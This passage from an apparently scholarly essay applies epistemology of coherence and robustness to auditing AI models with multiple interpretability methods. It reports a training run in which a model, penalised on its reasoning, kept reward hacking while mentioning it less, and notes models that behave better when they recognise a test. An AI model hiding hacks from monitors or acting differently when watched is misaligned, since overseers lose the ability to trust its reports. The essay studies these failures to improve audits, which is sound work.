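and the probability of a fault after two clean results is 0.0111/0.9111, or 1.2%. As developers add methods, the share of visible faults that get through shrinks towards zero, but the invisible ones remain. The probability of a fault therefore never falls below 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%.

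| Clean results | Fault probability, independent methods | Fault probability, 10% of faults invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2.17% | 2.17% |
| Two | 0.44% | 1.22% |
| Three | 0.09% | 1.11% |

The methods in the last column are not conditionally independent. When one of them misses a fault, the next misses it 56% of the time instead of 20%. A developer could not discover this from the methods' separate miss rates or from the clean results, which are the same in both columns. The developer would have to run the methods on the same known faults and count how often they miss the same ones. Even this test would cover only faults that somebody knew how to plant.

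### Whether agreement can create credibility

Lewis held that each witness needs some initial credibility, however slight, for their agreement to count. BonJour, then a coherentist, accepted Lewis's example but replied in 1985 that the witnesses need none. If they are truly independent and their stories cohere closely enough, he argued, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth.

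Michael Huemer published a probabilistic argument against BonJour in 1997, and the philosopher Erik Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gave a more general one. For two witnesses who report the same thing, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The reports are conditionally independent.
2. Neither has any credibility of its own, so $P(A\mid E_1)=P(A\mid E_2)=P(A)$.
3. A report can leave the probability of $A$ unchanged only if it is as likely when $A$ is false as when $A$ is true.
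4. Each report therefore multiplies the odds on $A$ by 1.
5. So $P(A\mid E_1,E_2)=P(A)$, and the agreement adds nothing.

If each of two conditionally independent reports raises the probability of $A$, even slightly, the two together raise it more than either does alone. Like Lewis, Olsson concludes that coherence can amplify credibility but cannot create it. This favours *weak foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, perhaps too little to justify holding them, and that coherence with other beliefs can increase it.

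BonJour's claim may have seemed plausible because "no credibility" is ambiguous. A witness who raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 1% to 11% is not believable alone, but has plenty of credibility in Lewis's sense. William Roche has argued that BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the claim as likely to be false as true. With 100 suspects, such a report would raise the probability from 1% to 50%, and a second would raise it to 99%. The theorem does not refute this version of BonJour's view, but Lewis would have had no reason to disagree with it.

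Huemer (2006), in his review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, explains that a sceptic can still raise two objections when sources have some credibility. People who appeal to agreement need to know how credible each source is, and they need grounds for believing that the sources are independent. Developers face the same objections, because methods that did well on planted faults may do worse on natural ones, or may all miss the same faults.

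### More coherent but less likely to be true

A weak foundationalist might still hope that, among sources with some credibility, more coherent reports are more likely to be true. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that more coherent reports are often less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a simpler case. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they cannot be more probable, because adding a claim to a conjunction never makes it more likely to be true.

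Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this comparison leaves out evidence, namely that Jane, Carl and Rick made their reports. Rick's report can make the other two more believable. Once the probabilities take account of who reported what, a longer and more coherent set of claims can be more probable than a shorter one.

The hope did not survive for long in its general form. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson proved in a different way in 2005, that no measure of coherence always ranks the more probable set of reports higher. As Huemer sets them out, Olsson's assumptions are:

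- **Individual credibility:** each source does better than chance.
- **Conditional independence:** once the facts are fixed, no source's report affects another's.
- **Coherence depends only on content:** the degree of coherence is a function of how probable the reported claims are, separately and in combination.
- **Other things being equal:** a fair comparison fixes every factor that is independent of coherence, such as how reliable the sources are.

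The first two assumptions are concessions to the coherentist, since agreement between worthless or colluding witnesses has little chance of indicating the truth.

Lewis's witnesses can illustrate Olsson's strategy. Suppose that two witnesses both name Smith, in one case from 100 suspects and in another from only five. The probability that Smith is guilty depends on how likely each witness was to know:

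| Chance that each witness knows | Five suspects | 100 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 60% |
| 1% | 22% | 4% |

Agreement on one name out of 100 is a better sign that the witnesses know something than agreement on one out of five, but Smith's guilt was also less probable to begin with. Which effect is larger depends on the witnesses. On Shogenji's measure, the agreement scores 100 with 100 suspects and 5 with five, so the bottom row is a counterexample to it. A measure that ranked the two cases in the opposite order would fail in the top row. Some measures give all cases of complete agreement the same score, so they don't help us decide which of these two reports to believe.

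Lewis's dispute with BonJour ended in weak foundationalism's favour, but these later theorems also count against weak foundationalists if they expect greater coherence always to bring greater probability. In the fault example, a developer can't infer the probability of a fault from the agreement between methods alone, because it depends on how often each method misses faults and how often they miss the same ones.

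### Huemer's replies

Huemer later came to think that his 1997 argument did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper, he argues that coherentists can reject several of the assumptions behind these results, although he still finds their theory implausible.

He starts with conditional independence. Its purpose was to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but a weaker condition is enough for the coherentist: given that the first witness asserts $A$, the second is more likely to agree if $A$ is true than if it is false. Two worthless sources can meet this condition. Suppose that each of two methods passes half of all models, whether or not they are faulty. On sound models the two always give the same result, and on faulty models they agree only by chance. Either result alone leaves the probability of a fault at 10%. But both methods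 pass 50% of sound models and only 25% of faulty ones, so two passes lower it to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.25}{0.1\times 0.25+0.9\times 0.5}\approx 5.3\%.$$

Here agreement does create credibility that neither method has alone. But 50% of sound models and 25% of faulty ones fail both methods, so two failures would be as good evidence as two passes that the model is sound. Huemer proves that if neither source has credibility alone, his condition always implies that two witnesses who both decline to assert something provide evidence for it.

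To avoid this, Huemer redefines what it means for a single source to lack credibility. On the new definition, a report of $A$ leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged if the other source does not also report $A$. This definition is consistent with everything else coherentists want, and it does not imply that silence from both sources is evidence.

But a source that meets the new definition is also credible in the ordinary sense. Clean results from both methods are more likely if the model is sound, while a clean result from only one is equally likely either way. A clean result from the first method is therefore more likely overall if the model is sound, so someone who has heard only that result should already be more confident in the model. A coherentist could answer that the first result helps only because it makes agreement more likely, which is true of these numbers. But it is hard to see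 why anyone would believe that two methods were related in this way without having tested them together on known faults. Huemer had already remarked in 2006 that coherentists would find such an assumption no easier to justify than individual credibility and independence.

His objections to the later theorems are stronger. One is to the assumption that coherence depends only on content. When one witness tells the same story twice, the contents match as well as if two people had told it, but the repetition adds no support. Similarly, running a deterministic probe twice on the same activations gives two clean results but leaves the probability of a fault at 2.2%, while clean results from two independent methods lower it to 0.44%.

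Huemer also objects to the way the theorems hold other things equal. Smith's guilt had a starting probability of 20% with five suspects and 1% with 100. Starting probabilities are not a matter of coherence, so a fair comparison should hold them fixed. When they are fixed, higher coherence on Shogenji's measure does mean a higher probability of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the more things people hold fixed in this defence, the closer they come to making coherence lead to truth by definition.

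*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that the argument against BonJour does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Ted Poston argues that the result comes from the probabilistic framework and does not affect Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. But Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so it is already a form of weak foundationalism.

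The theorems threaten coherentism less than they seem to, because a report has "individual credibility" if it makes a claim more probable, even if people need other beliefs to be justified in relying on it. For example, a clean result from a probe is evidence of soundness because the probe catches faults, and planted-fault tests are developers' reason for believing that it does. A coherentist can therefore accept every step of Olsson's argument and add that each source gets its credibility from the rest of what people believe. *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* draws a related distinction between how justified a proposition is and how strongly it confirms others.

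Coherence may also be a useful, though fallible, guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, more coherent sets were more probable in most cases on nearly all the established measures of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when direct evidence is lacking. Incoherence is often more informative than coherence. In the fault example, a single alarm outweighs any number of clean results, because the methods never raise false alarms.

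The coherentist can no longer infer from agreement alone that a result is true. Developers who report that four methods agree give a reason to believe the result only if they also say how often each method would have given that answer if the model were faulty, and how far the methods' failures overlap.

### Two-legged safety arguments

Safety engineers faced this problem long before interpretability was applied to language models. Assessors of software for critical systems, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, often can't establish the required reliability with one kind of evidence. A British defence standard suggested an argument with two "legs", one based on a proof that the program is correct and the other on statistical testing. The idea comes from hardware. If either of two devices can shut down a reactor, the pair is at least as reliable as the better device.

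Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, asked whether arguments behave in the same way. They considered the claim that a system fails less than once per 1,000 times it has to act. The testing leg of the argument is a long run of tests without a failure. It depends on the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. The verification leg is a successful check of the program against its specification, so it depends on the specification being right. To be cautious, they assumed that a wrong oracle would never report a failure and that any program would pass against a wrong specification. They then derived a formula for an assessor's confidence in the claim, with twelve adjustable quantities.

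In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg of the argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. That improvement depends on a favourable choice of starting beliefs. The figures imply that the oracle had a 29% chance of being wrong if the specification was wrong, and a 62% chance if the specification was right. Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite in practice, since people who misunderstand what a system should do will probably misjudge its outputs as well. In another example, a wrong specification raised the chance of a wrong oracle from 12.5% to 50%. Verification alone left a doubt of 12%, testing alone left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%, so adding verification to testing reduced the doubt only slightly.

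They also found a case in which the second leg did harm. The assessor's confidence in the claim was as follows:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Verification only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The test results and the verification each support the claim on their own. But an assessor who already has the test results should become less confident in the claim after learning that the program also passed verification, with doubt increasing almost ninetyfold.

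This happens because the assessor in this example thinks that if either the specification or the oracle is wrong, the other probably is too. At the start, the assessor is almost certain that both are right, but also believes that very few programs are perfect and that an imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. Since any program would pass against a wrong specification, a pass is a sign that the specification may be wrong. After the tests alone, the probability that the specification and the oracle were both wrong was 0.04%. The successful verification raised it to 3.7%, and if the oracle was wrong, the 10,006 successful tests gave no evidence that the program was correct.

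The example refutes the general principle that a second supporting argument must increase confidence. Littlewood and Wright do not say that the effect occurs with real experts and systems. Some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, and their cautious assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They found no case in which tests without failures lowered confidence after a successful verification, and they suspect that their model rules it out.

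Auditors of AI models could encounter the same effect. In the fault example, most models should produce a clean result, so getting one casts hardly any doubt on the method. But suppose an audit tool normally finds several minor problems in every model. If it finds none in a new model, the tool may have stopped working, perhaps because someone connected it to the wrong layer. If other tools use the same stored activations, their clean results are in doubt as well.

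### Whether varied evidence confirms more

Scientists generally prefer evidence from different sources to more evidence from one source. In philosophy, the *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) showed that the thesis can fail, because two positive results from one instrument sometimes confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one positive result from each of two instruments.

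The model in Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, explains why. An instrument is fully reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ each time, whatever the truth. Two instruments are better than one only if

$$2(1-a)(1-r)<1.$$

Suppose $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2 and 10% of models have a fault. Two alarms from separate detectors raise the probability of a fault to 36%, but two alarms from the same detector raise it to 45%. A randomiser would seldom sound twice, so a second alarm from the same detector is evidence that it works. When the alarms come from separate detectors, each has sounded only once, so there is less reason to trust either.

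Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are often biased in a consistent direction rather than random. If a broken detector either always sounds or never does, a second alarm from the same detector adds no information. With the same numbers, two alarms from one detector leave the probability of a fault at 20%, the same as after one alarm, while one alarm from each of two detectors still raises it to 36%. Consistent bias is the more realistic assumption for most interpretability tools, because a mislabelled probe makes the same mistake every time. The randomiser better describes an investigating agent whose answers vary from run to run.

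Even with consistent bias, the variety of evidence thesis does not always hold. Claveau found that gradually making two sources more independent could sometimes weaken the confirmation, though only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent, and that the counterexamples disappear with a better one.

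Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found failures of another kind, which can occur even when the sources are probably reliable. They also count evidence as varied when it tests different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose that a detector has a 90% chance of working, and that if it is broken, it is as likely to be stuck on "alarm" as on "clear". It can look for two symptoms, each of which appears in 20% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. An alarm for one symptom raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 21%. If the detector also gives an alarm for the other symptom, the probability falls to 15%, because even a faulty model rarely has both symptoms and the most likely explanation is now that the detector is stuck. Checking the first symptom again would have left the probability at 21%, so the less varied evidence confirms the fault more strongly.

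Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, point out that the thesis fails for different reasons in different models. In their model, a biased source favours positive results but still responds to the truth, as a drug company's own trial might. Whether repeating a study is better than varying it then depends on how well biased and unbiased studies distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, not on how likely bias is.

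Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". They also prove that, in their model, separate instruments testing separate consequences always confirm a hypothesis more than the same instrument testing the same consequence. The exceptions mostly arise because people learn about an instrument and a hypothesis from the same results, so developers can avoid many of them by testing their instruments separately on known faults.

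Variety matters most when methods share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every existing method, and two clean results have brought the probability of a fault down to 1.2%. A third method of the same kind, which also misses 20% of faults, would lower it only to 1.1%. A cruder method that misses half of all faults, but catches half of those invisible to the existing methods, would lower it to 0.6%. A developer who chose between the two by overall miss rate would pick the less useful one.

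## How independent interpretability methods are

Two methods share a blind spot when the same thing can make both fail. A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder are designed differently, but both may miss information that a model does not store linearly. To judge how much weight to give their agreement, developers need to know what makes each method fail and whether those causes tend to occur together.

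### Microscopes and unrelated physics

Biologists who look through a microscope have to decide whether a structure belongs to the cell or comes from the instrument. In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that agreement between different kinds of microscope can settle this. One of his examples was a pattern of dense spots in blood platelets, which appears under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The argument runs roughly as follows:

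1. The two microscopes work by unrelated physical processes.
2. Both show the same spots in the same places.
3. If the spots were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have produced the same artefact by coincidence.
4. Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely.
5. So the spots are probably real.

The first premise is the hard one to establish. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote Hacking's phrase for such processes, "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", and describe a case in which biologists wrongly thought they had evidence of this kind. Around 1960 the biologist Fitz-James reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, after seeing it with both light and electron microscopes in bacteria preserved in several ways. Other biologists spent years trying to work out what mesosomes did, but most scientists now think they were artefacts. Although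 the microscopes differed, the results all relied on the same technique for preparing the samples.

A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA can transform one type of bacteria into another. Critics pointed out that all six came from samples purified in the same way, which might have contained up to 5% protein. Avery and colleagues turned out to be right about DNA, although the same impurity could have misled all six tests, as the critics said.

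Some shared assumptions are harmless because nobody has reason to doubt them. Stegenga and Menon note that two instruments can both rely on wave optics without weakening the case for what they show. Similarly, it hardly matters that two interpretability methods both assume computers multiply matrices correctly. A shared assumption that models store concepts along straight directions would be a much greater concern, because researchers dispute it.

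Even when two methods rely on unrelated physics, their results can each support a hypothesis alone but count against it together. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The problem arises from how often the two features occur together in each group, even though the tests for hair and blood have nothing in common.

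Conditional independence would rule out such cases, but people seldom know enough to establish it. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to explain what makes evidence diverse. He prefers an *eliminative* account, on which a new method adds diversity by ruling out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Auditors can use this standard without knowing any joint probabilities. They can list the ways a probe's result might be misleading and ask which of them would also make the next method's result misleading.

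### Chains, cables and beetles

Why several routes to a conclusion are so valuable, if they really are independent, is a matter of arithmetic. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compares a chain of reasoning with a set of separate arguments for the same conclusion. If each step or argument fails with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{chain of } m \text{ steps holds}) = (1-p)^m, \qquad P(\text{all } m \text{ arguments fail}) = p^m.$$

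With $p = 0.1$ and $m = 5$, the chain holds 59% of the time, while the five separate arguments all fail once in 100,000 cases. Wimsatt concludes that when people make mistakes, a theory with many cross-connections is more reliable than one derived from a few axioms. His conclusion favours the coherentist's view of knowledge over Descartes's. A modest foundationalist can also accept this conclusion, because separate arguments can start from different basic beliefs.

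The figure of one in 100,000 depends entirely on independence, and Wimsatt warns that good researchers can wrongly assume it for years. His example is group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help some groups outlast others. Twelve mathematical models allowed for group selection, but almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. He went on to find five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five.

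The modellers had not agreed on this beforehand, and some of them were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt traces the error to common simplifying strategies and to a habit of seeing groups as mere collections of individuals. Methods can therefore share a mistake because their inventors think alike, even if none of them copied another.

### What interpretability methods have in common

Many interpretability researchers look for directions in a model's activations. If a model encodes a hidden goal in a way that no single direction captures, a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder could both miss it for the same reason. Adding a steering vector would not help much, since it is also a direction.

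Methods can depend on the same prompts as well as the same mathematics. Activation patching and ablation change a model in different ways, but if researchers run both on the same dozen sentence templates, both may pick out components that respond to the templates' wording. *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that researchers accept a circuit only if interventions on it have large enough effects, in a consistent direction, across inputs that vary in wording but keep the same meaning. This protects against results that depend on particular wording, but a fault in the intervention itself could still affect the results for every version of the input.

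Two probes can share an error that comes from their training labels, even if one reads layer 10 and the other layer 20. If the true answer in every training example was also the answer the task prescribed, both probes could be tracking the prescribed answer. A more complex classifier trained on those examples could make the same mistake, so its agreement with the probes would be poor evidence that any of them tracks truth.

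Two methods are even less independent when one uses the other's output. For example, researchers often fit a probe and then steer the model along the direction it finds. Steering can show whether that direction affects the model's output, but it cannot find a second direction that the probe missed. Similarly, Mechanistic Validity points out that researchers used mainly one family of interventions both to find and to test GPT-2 small's circuit for "Mary and John" sentences.

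In a subtler example, Sun and Toneva (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026) try to tell whether two models solve a task in the same way without first working out how either does it. They alter the parts of each model outside its circuit, which should not change how it solves the task. They then check whether the altered copies of one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model. A score near 1 means the two models are hard to tell apart.

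For the "Mary and John" task, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from two earlier studies, which had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits. Their scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with the earlier studies. This agreement is weaker support for their method than it looks, because a mistake in the earlier circuits would have affected both the scores and the findings they matched. Better evidence comes from 600 models that Sun and Toneva built to run six known algorithms. The scores averaged 0.43 among the algorithms that sort numbers and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

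Finally, the same AI system may interpret the results of every method. Researchers might have one language model describe both the features of a sparse autoencoder and single neurons. If that model tends to write "deception" for any text about secrets, both sets of labels will contain the error, and a search for "deception" will turn up neurons and features that seem to confirm each other. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator built on Claude searches descriptions of another Claude model's activations. Both the tool that produces the descriptions and the investigator could miss something that Claude models in general fail to notice.

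### Pairs with different weaknesses

Weight analysis and interventions come closer to the independence in Hacking's example, where the instruments rely on unrelated physics. Researchers analyse an attention head's weights by multiplying together the matrices that determine what the head writes when it attends to a given word. If attending to "Mary" makes the output "Mary" more likely, and the same holds for other names, the head is built to copy names. Researchers do this without running the model on any prompt, so badly chosen prompts can't mislead them. However, they learn only what the head would do if it attended to a name, and the model might never use it that way.

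Interventions have nearly the opposite weaknesses. They can show that a head matters for a particular sentence, but the result depends on which sentences researchers choose and on whether the model would produce the altered activations by itself. An error that affected both methods would have to come from something other than these weaknesses.

In GPT-2 small, weight analysis and interventions agree about several name movers. According to Mechanistic Validity, the weights of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 have the structure needed for copying names, and ablating 9.9 alone reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" by about 1.2 points. This is good evidence for the label "name mover". The evidence would be stronger if someone had searched the weights of all 144 heads and found the same ones, but researchers have used the weights mainly to check heads they had already identified through interventions.

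Measurements of a model's internals and observations of its behaviour tend to fail for different reasons. A behavioural test may mislead because the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, while a probe may mislead because researchers mislabelled what it detects. Clean results from one of each therefore rule out more than clean results from two behavioural tests would.

Even this pair is only partly independent. If researchers take both results from the same session, and the model treats that session as a test, its activations and its answers may both be atypical. Researchers also use behaviour to check what a probe's readings mean, so Cooney and colleagues could test lie detectors only on lies that somebody had exposed.

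### Overlap scores

When methods produce circuits, researchers can measure their agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose interventions pick out the 26 heads of the "Mary and John" circuit, and a separate analysis of the weights picks out 24 heads, 20 of which are the same. The two circuits contain 26 + 24 − 20 = 30 different heads, so the score is 20/30, or about 0.67. The 26-head circuit is real, but the other numbers are invented.

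The score of 0.67 should be compared with what chance would produce. If the weight analysis had picked 24 of the model's 144 heads at random, about four would have been in the circuit, for a score of about 0.1. But if both methods had picked at random from the same 60 heads, perhaps because those heads write the largest outputs, they would have shared about ten heads and scored about 0.26. A common bias can therefore raise the score even if neither method has found anything about names.

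In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske designed a test for this problem, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Imagine that people rate their own anxiety and shyness, and that their friends rate them too. Some people give themselves high ratings on everything, so self-rated anxiety may correlate with self-rated shyness even if the two traits are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Write $r_{ia,jb}$ for the correlation between trait $i$ measured by method $a$ and trait $j$ measured by method $b$. For different traits $i$ and $j$ and different methods $a$ and $b$, we want

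$$r_{ia,ib} > r_{ia,jb} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{ia,ib} > r_{ia,ja}.$$

The first condition is that results from two methods agree more when both measure the same trait than when they measure different traits. The second, which is harder to meet, is that results from different methods measuring the same trait agree more than results from one method measuring different traits.

For circuits, the traits are tasks and the correlations are overlap scores. Suppose the "Mary and John" circuits found from interventions and from weights overlap by 0.67, but interventions also produce a circuit for picking a later year that overlaps with their "Mary and John" circuit by 0.75. The second condition then fails, because 0.75 is higher than 0.67. The interventions may be finding heads that matter for almost any text, or the two tasks may really use mostly the same heads. Either way, the 0.67 is no longer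 good evidence of a mechanism specific to names.

Two tasks and two methods give six pairs to compare. Mechanistic Validity sets these out in a matrix but fills in only one, interventions against weights on "Mary and John", with a rough estimate of 0.61. No one has reported a systematic comparison even for that pair. The "Mary and John" circuit is the most thoroughly studied in the field, so probably few others have had the full test.

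Overlap also depends on what each method is designed to find. He and colleagues certified a three-head set for the same task. Its overlap with the 26-head circuit can't exceed 3/26, or 0.12, even though the two results are compatible.

### How well circuit-finding methods agree in practice

If a method gives different results when it is repeated, it can hardly agree with other methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested this kind of consistency in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They studied the "Mary and John" task, picking a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. To find circuits, they used *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection between components would change the output. This is much faster than patching every connection separately.

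They ran the search many times with different data. In one condition they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with repeats allowed, which imitates the luck of the draw in a limited sample. In the others they used fresh examples or paraphrased the prompts. The results, averaged over models and tasks, were as follows:

| What changed between searches | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagreed |
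|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh examples | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

(They did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so the last row covers fewer tasks.) They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. The average here was far below that, and the circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

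Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched connections in GPT-2 small exactly, instead of estimating their effects with gradients, each connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. When a search keeps only the highest-scoring connections, small differences in scores can produce quite different circuits.

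They also kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the search. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they ran seven variants of one family of methods and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the "Mary and John" task, the overlap was as low as 0.071, where a circuit of nine connections shared only one with the typical circuit of six. On the task of picking a later year, a circuit of ten connections shared three with the typical circuit of 28, an overlap of 0.086. These two circuits performed about equally well, each giving a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

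The variants agreed much more on matching verbs to subjects, where every circuit's overlap with the typical circuit was at least 0.53. Yet all seven circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Judged by overlap alone, they would seem more trustworthy than the circuits for picking a later year, which reproduced the model's answers far better.

These results come from one family of methods and three simple tasks. The overlap score also gives minor and vital connections equal weight, so the circuits might share a stable core even if many of their connections change between runs. Still, comparing two methods by running each once gives only weak evidence either way, because a low overlap between their circuits might be no lower than the overlap between two runs of the same method.

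How researchers test a circuit can matter as much as how they search for it. In 2024 Miller and colleagues showed that the 26-head circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's performance when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with averages, but less than half under other kinds of ablation. Mechanistic Validity therefore treats the circuit's sufficiency as conditional on the ablation method.

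### A penalty that silenced one source

Methods that start out independent may not stay that way, because developers keep training the models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

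Talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

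Someone who had only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. To see what happened to the value of clean reasoning, suppose that 10% of solutions are hacks and that the model never mentions a hack when there is none. At the start of the run, the probability that a solution with clean reasoning is a hack would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.112}{0.1 \times 0.112 + 0.9} \approx 1.2\%.$$

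By the end it would be 3.9%. The reasoning would look equally clean in both cases, and an auditor who relied on the hit rate from the start of training would be more than three times too optimistic.

Omissions in the model's reasoning could also affect other methods. Suppose researchers train a probe for reward hacking and use the model's own reasoning to label its solutions as hacks or honest work. By the end of this run, they would label more than a third of the hacks as honest. The probe might learn to pass exactly those hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, and the two methods would then agree because the probe's training labels came from the reasoning.

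Training against several detectors at once would create a different dependence. If a developer penalises every solution that either a probe or a reader of the model's reasoning flags, the model can avoid the penalty by hacking less or by hacking in ways that neither detects. To the extent that it does the second, both methods will miss its remaining hacks, however independent the methods were before training. Developers who want agreement between methods to count as evidence should therefore keep at least one good method out of training, and measure again after training how often the methods miss the same faults.

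### What disagreement can teach

Disagreement between methods is itself evidence, though low overlap scores and conflicting results may seem to weaken the case for trusting a model on the strength of many methods. Wimsatt counts explaining disagreements as one of the basic steps in comparing methods, along with finding what the methods agree on. Scientists can use a mismatch to recalibrate an instrument or to find the conditions under which a result holds.

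Disagreement between sources can be informative. In the Gemini run, the problem showed up as a conflict between the reasoning and the solutions. In the coding session with the invented test run, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder was useful because its description contradicted what the model had written. Two sources that always agreed would have been useless in either case. The 26-head circuit gave different results under different ablations, which suggests that the circuit relies on some of what the other heads normally supply.

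However, researchers learn from a disagreement only if they investigate it, and they often don't. Popular older tools such as LIME and SHAP score how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction. Different tools often give conflicting scores, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. When they asked practitioners how they dealt with these conflicts, many relied on ad hoc rules. Researchers who study language models now mostly use other methods, but choosing a favourite method would be no better for settling a dispute about circuits.

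Researchers can also explain a disagreement away. Some of the evidence on mesosomes conflicted even at the time, but Fitz-James attributed the conflicting results to differences in experimental setup, then presented the agreement among the rest as evidence that mesosomes were real. An auditing team with one alarm and three clean results could just as easily blame the alarm on the layer, the prompts or the threshold. Any of these might be the real cause, but the team can find out only by changing the suspect part and rerunning the method on both the audited model and a model with a known fault.

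## What each view demands before a model is trusted

When an auditing team reruns a doubtful method on a model with a known fault, it uses some of its beliefs to check others, as a coherentist would expect. It also relies on what appears on the screen, as a foundationalist would expect. Some philosophers have tried to combine both kinds of support in one theory, and others think both views depend on something they overlook.

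### Between the raft and the pyramid

Susan Haack proposed the best-known compromise, *foundherentism*, in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993). She compares knowledge to a crossword, in which the clues stand for experience and the entries already filled in stand for a person's other beliefs. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well its clue and the crossing entries support it, how secure those crossing entries are independently of it, and how much of the puzzle is complete.

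Haack answers the charge of circularity by requiring that the crossing entries in her crossword analogy be secure on other grounds. When a probe and a steering result are each used as evidence for the other, the steering result supports the probe only to the extent that researchers have grounds for the steering result that don't come from the probe.

Peter Tramel objected in 2008 that foundherentism is a kind of foundationalism. If a clue gives a crossword entry some support that comes from no other entry, the entry has a little justification of its own, which is all that weak foundationalists require. Haack holds that experience never fully justifies a belief by itself, so no belief is basic. The disagreement may be mostly about the word "basic", but Haack adds something by also considering how much of the crossword is complete, because an audit can go well and still leave most of a model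 unexamined.

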